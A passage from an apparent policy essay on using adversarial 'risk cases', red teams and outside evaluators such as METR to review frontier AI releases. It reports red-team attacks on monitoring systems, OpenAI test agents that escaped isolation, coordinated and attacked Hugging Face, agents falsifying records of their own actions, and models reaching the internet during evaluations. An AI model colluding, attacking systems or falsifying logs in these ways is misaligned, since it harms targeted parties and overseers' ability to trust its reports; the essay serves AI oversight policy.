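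Earlier that month, Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In October, Anthropic gave access to six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted text. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with less access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

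METR is funded by donations and takes no pay from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It therefore has no fee to lose, unlike the auditors hired by Gujarat's factories, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them.

### A case against deployment

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main adversarial alternative. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if released in a particular setting. The developer writes the case, and an evaluator such as a regulator assesses it. The developer may leave out a threat and the evaluator may not notice, a weakness that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson had pointed out in other industries. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after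 the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, and suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would concentrate on possible failures.

Clymer and colleagues propose that the evaluator read both the developer's safety case and a risk case written by independent experts. The two sides would answer each other over several rounds before the evaluator decided, in effect putting the AI system "on trial". They model the discussion on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, in which outside experts debate, often in public, and vote. They also suggest that regulators fund red teams, groups that look for ways to make a system fail, so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

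Clymer and colleagues don't propose paying the red team more if the regulator blocks the system. The team would argue for blocking it because that is its assignment, so Dewatripont and Tirole's cost calculation doesn't apply directly. Part of Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning still seems to apply, although Clymer and colleagues don't make the argument. A neutral auditor who has barely searched can submit a clean report that looks just like one from an auditor who searched hard and found nothing, whereas a red team that has barely searched has no case to submit.

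The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) took up the idea as a remedy for safety cases that cover only some risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) warned of "paper safety", in which badly made safety cases become a bureaucratic exercise in approving whatever the developer has written. An appointed opponent could make this less likely, but nobody appears to have tested a full risk case against a full safety case before a regulator.

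The closest trials are two exercises listed by METR (2026). In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities, which suggests that reviewers who set out to break a safeguard find flaws its owner has missed. But the developers had agreed to the exercises, no outside judge weighed the results, and no neutral team searched the same systems for comparison.

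### Paying reviewers for what they find

Tirole's argument for paying two advocates no longer applies when the payer can reward evidence directly. With AI systems, the payer can do this mainly for evidence of danger. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can easily prove a system has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it. Proving that the system lacks the ability is harder, because the system might do better with different instructions or deliberately hide what it can do.

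A regulator could therefore pay a bounty for each flaw that it can reproduce, but it has no equally reliable way to pay for proof that there are no flaws. This implies that a reviewer paid this way would search like an opponent of deployment, even if the regulator called the reviewer neutral. On a plain reading, the Illinois law rules out bounties within its audits because it bans pay that depends on results, which includes a bonus for finding a flaw as well as a bonus for finding none.

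The ban on fees that depend on the results doesn't protect the auditor from losing the client. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer, which would rehire it with probability 0.9 after a clean report and 0.6 after a critical one. A critical report then costs the auditor an expected $60,000 in the following year alone. A regulator could remove this penalty by assigning auditors at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

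### What access let outsiders find

In the experiment by Block and colleagues, the adversarial procedure uncovered more only when the honest party had a clue to what the other was hiding. A critic who has only a developer's published documents may have no such clue. An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much access can matter.

That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days without a fee. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

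OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. The additional visits changed their account. They had thought a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work.

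Even with this access, the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions. The agreement excluded three questions that the author of a risk case would want to ask: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also couldn't run the main model involved, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on their work, but the investigators didn't see it in advance and had no mandate to check its claims. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, criticised the narrow scope and OpenAI's control over the text.

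The transcripts also weren't entirely hard evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though every case they found was a small test and easy to spot. There was too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that its analysis misled them. The economists' models allow for parties who falsify evidence, but here the system under investigation could falsify evidence without its developer knowing.

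### What developers and reviewers hold back

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. METR (2026) states that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text of an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model. Scripps News reported in November that redactions limited the detail METR could give when it studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

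A neutral reviewer may also hold back to protect its access. METR stands by the report's conclusions but acknowledges that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. If a regulator appointed an opposing reviewer and gave it a legal right of access, that reviewer would have less reason to worry about future invitations, but so would a neutral auditor with the same protections. This is therefore an argument for legal access more than for opposing reviewers.

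Milgrom and Roberts argue that a judge can counter concealment by being suspicious, but the judge must know what the party could have shown. METR's right to challenge redactions in public could give a regulator this knowledge. The regulator would learn that Anthropic had withheld something relevant and could count that against its safety case without reading the redacted material.

Putting the burden of proof on developers could have a similar effect. OpenAI said that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, a model it released in 2026, blocked every serious cyber "jailbreak" (a way round the safeguards) that testers had verified. But the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't test that final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If OpenAI had borne the burden of proof, a regulator could have treated its claim as unproven until the institute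 had checked it.

### Unequal means and an absent judge

An opponent without resources comparable to the developer's may produce a weak risk case that makes a dangerous system look safe. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compares them with the large teams of examiners inside big banks. Anthropic had used the same analogy, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* on the French news site Clubic. This is one vendor's opinion, but METR's experience in August supports the general concern.

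Outside reviewers need access to models as well as money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet the August investigators depended on OpenAI for about $400,000 of free model use. OpenAI also controlled how quickly they could use the models, and raised the limit tenfold over the three visits. Public funding would pay a red team's salaries, but a regulator would also have to secure its access to the model and enough computing power to test it.

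Someone also has to decide between the risk case and the safety case. Illinois requires yearly audits but no ruling before each release, and the White House accord sends the reviewer's findings to the company's own board. Adding an opponent to either arrangement would produce more criticism, but the company would still make the decision.

If a regulator did decide, it might not be able to follow the dispute. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that reviewing a safety case is subjective, that inadequate cases might pass, and that regulators may come to rely on the industry for information. An opponent would give them a second source. However, Froeb and colleagues' model implies that two partisan interpretations are most likely to mislead when the evidence is thin and the judge is unskilled, as may be true of many disputes about new AI systems. A panel of experts like the FDA's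 would therefore help the regulator weigh the two sides.

### Exaggeration, leaks and cost

An opponent may exaggerate the danger, and the very low probabilities involved make this hard to correct. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the developer estimates 0.01 per cent, and a regulator who can't tell which side is right takes the midpoint of the two estimates. An opponent who claims 0.2 per cent moves the midpoint to 0.105 per cent and blocks the system. The developer can't fully offset this by understating the danger, because even an estimate of zero would only lower the midpoint to the limit of 0.1 per cent.

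The regulator could reduce the problem by requiring the opponent to describe specific failures, demonstrate them when safe, and answer the developer's reply. Clymer and colleagues suggest harmless substitute tasks where a demonstration would be dangerous, though the two sides could then dispute whether the substitutes are fair. Neutral reviewers can err in the opposite direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't show that the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

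Companies also worry about exposing secrets to outside evaluators. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Outside testing can create other hazards. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during third-party evaluations.

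These objections also apply to neutral auditors, and some safeguards would work for either kind of reviewer. Illinois makes auditors follow the developer's security rules, and METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. An opponent might be more tempted to leak a damaging document. To limit this risk, the opponent could work from outside and send questions to neutral evaluators inside the company, who would check the records and report the answers. The evaluators could also tell the opponent which topics deserved attention, the kind of clue that helped in the laboratory. This arrangement is extrapolated from the experiments, and nobody seems to have tried it.

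The remaining objection is that a risk case requires paying a second team of experts and may delay a useful product. The opponent could save some effort by waiting for the developer's safety case and attacking the claims it depends on. But it would still have to search for threats the developer left out, which is the main reason to commission a risk case. A regulator could limit the expense by holding full trials only for the most capable systems.
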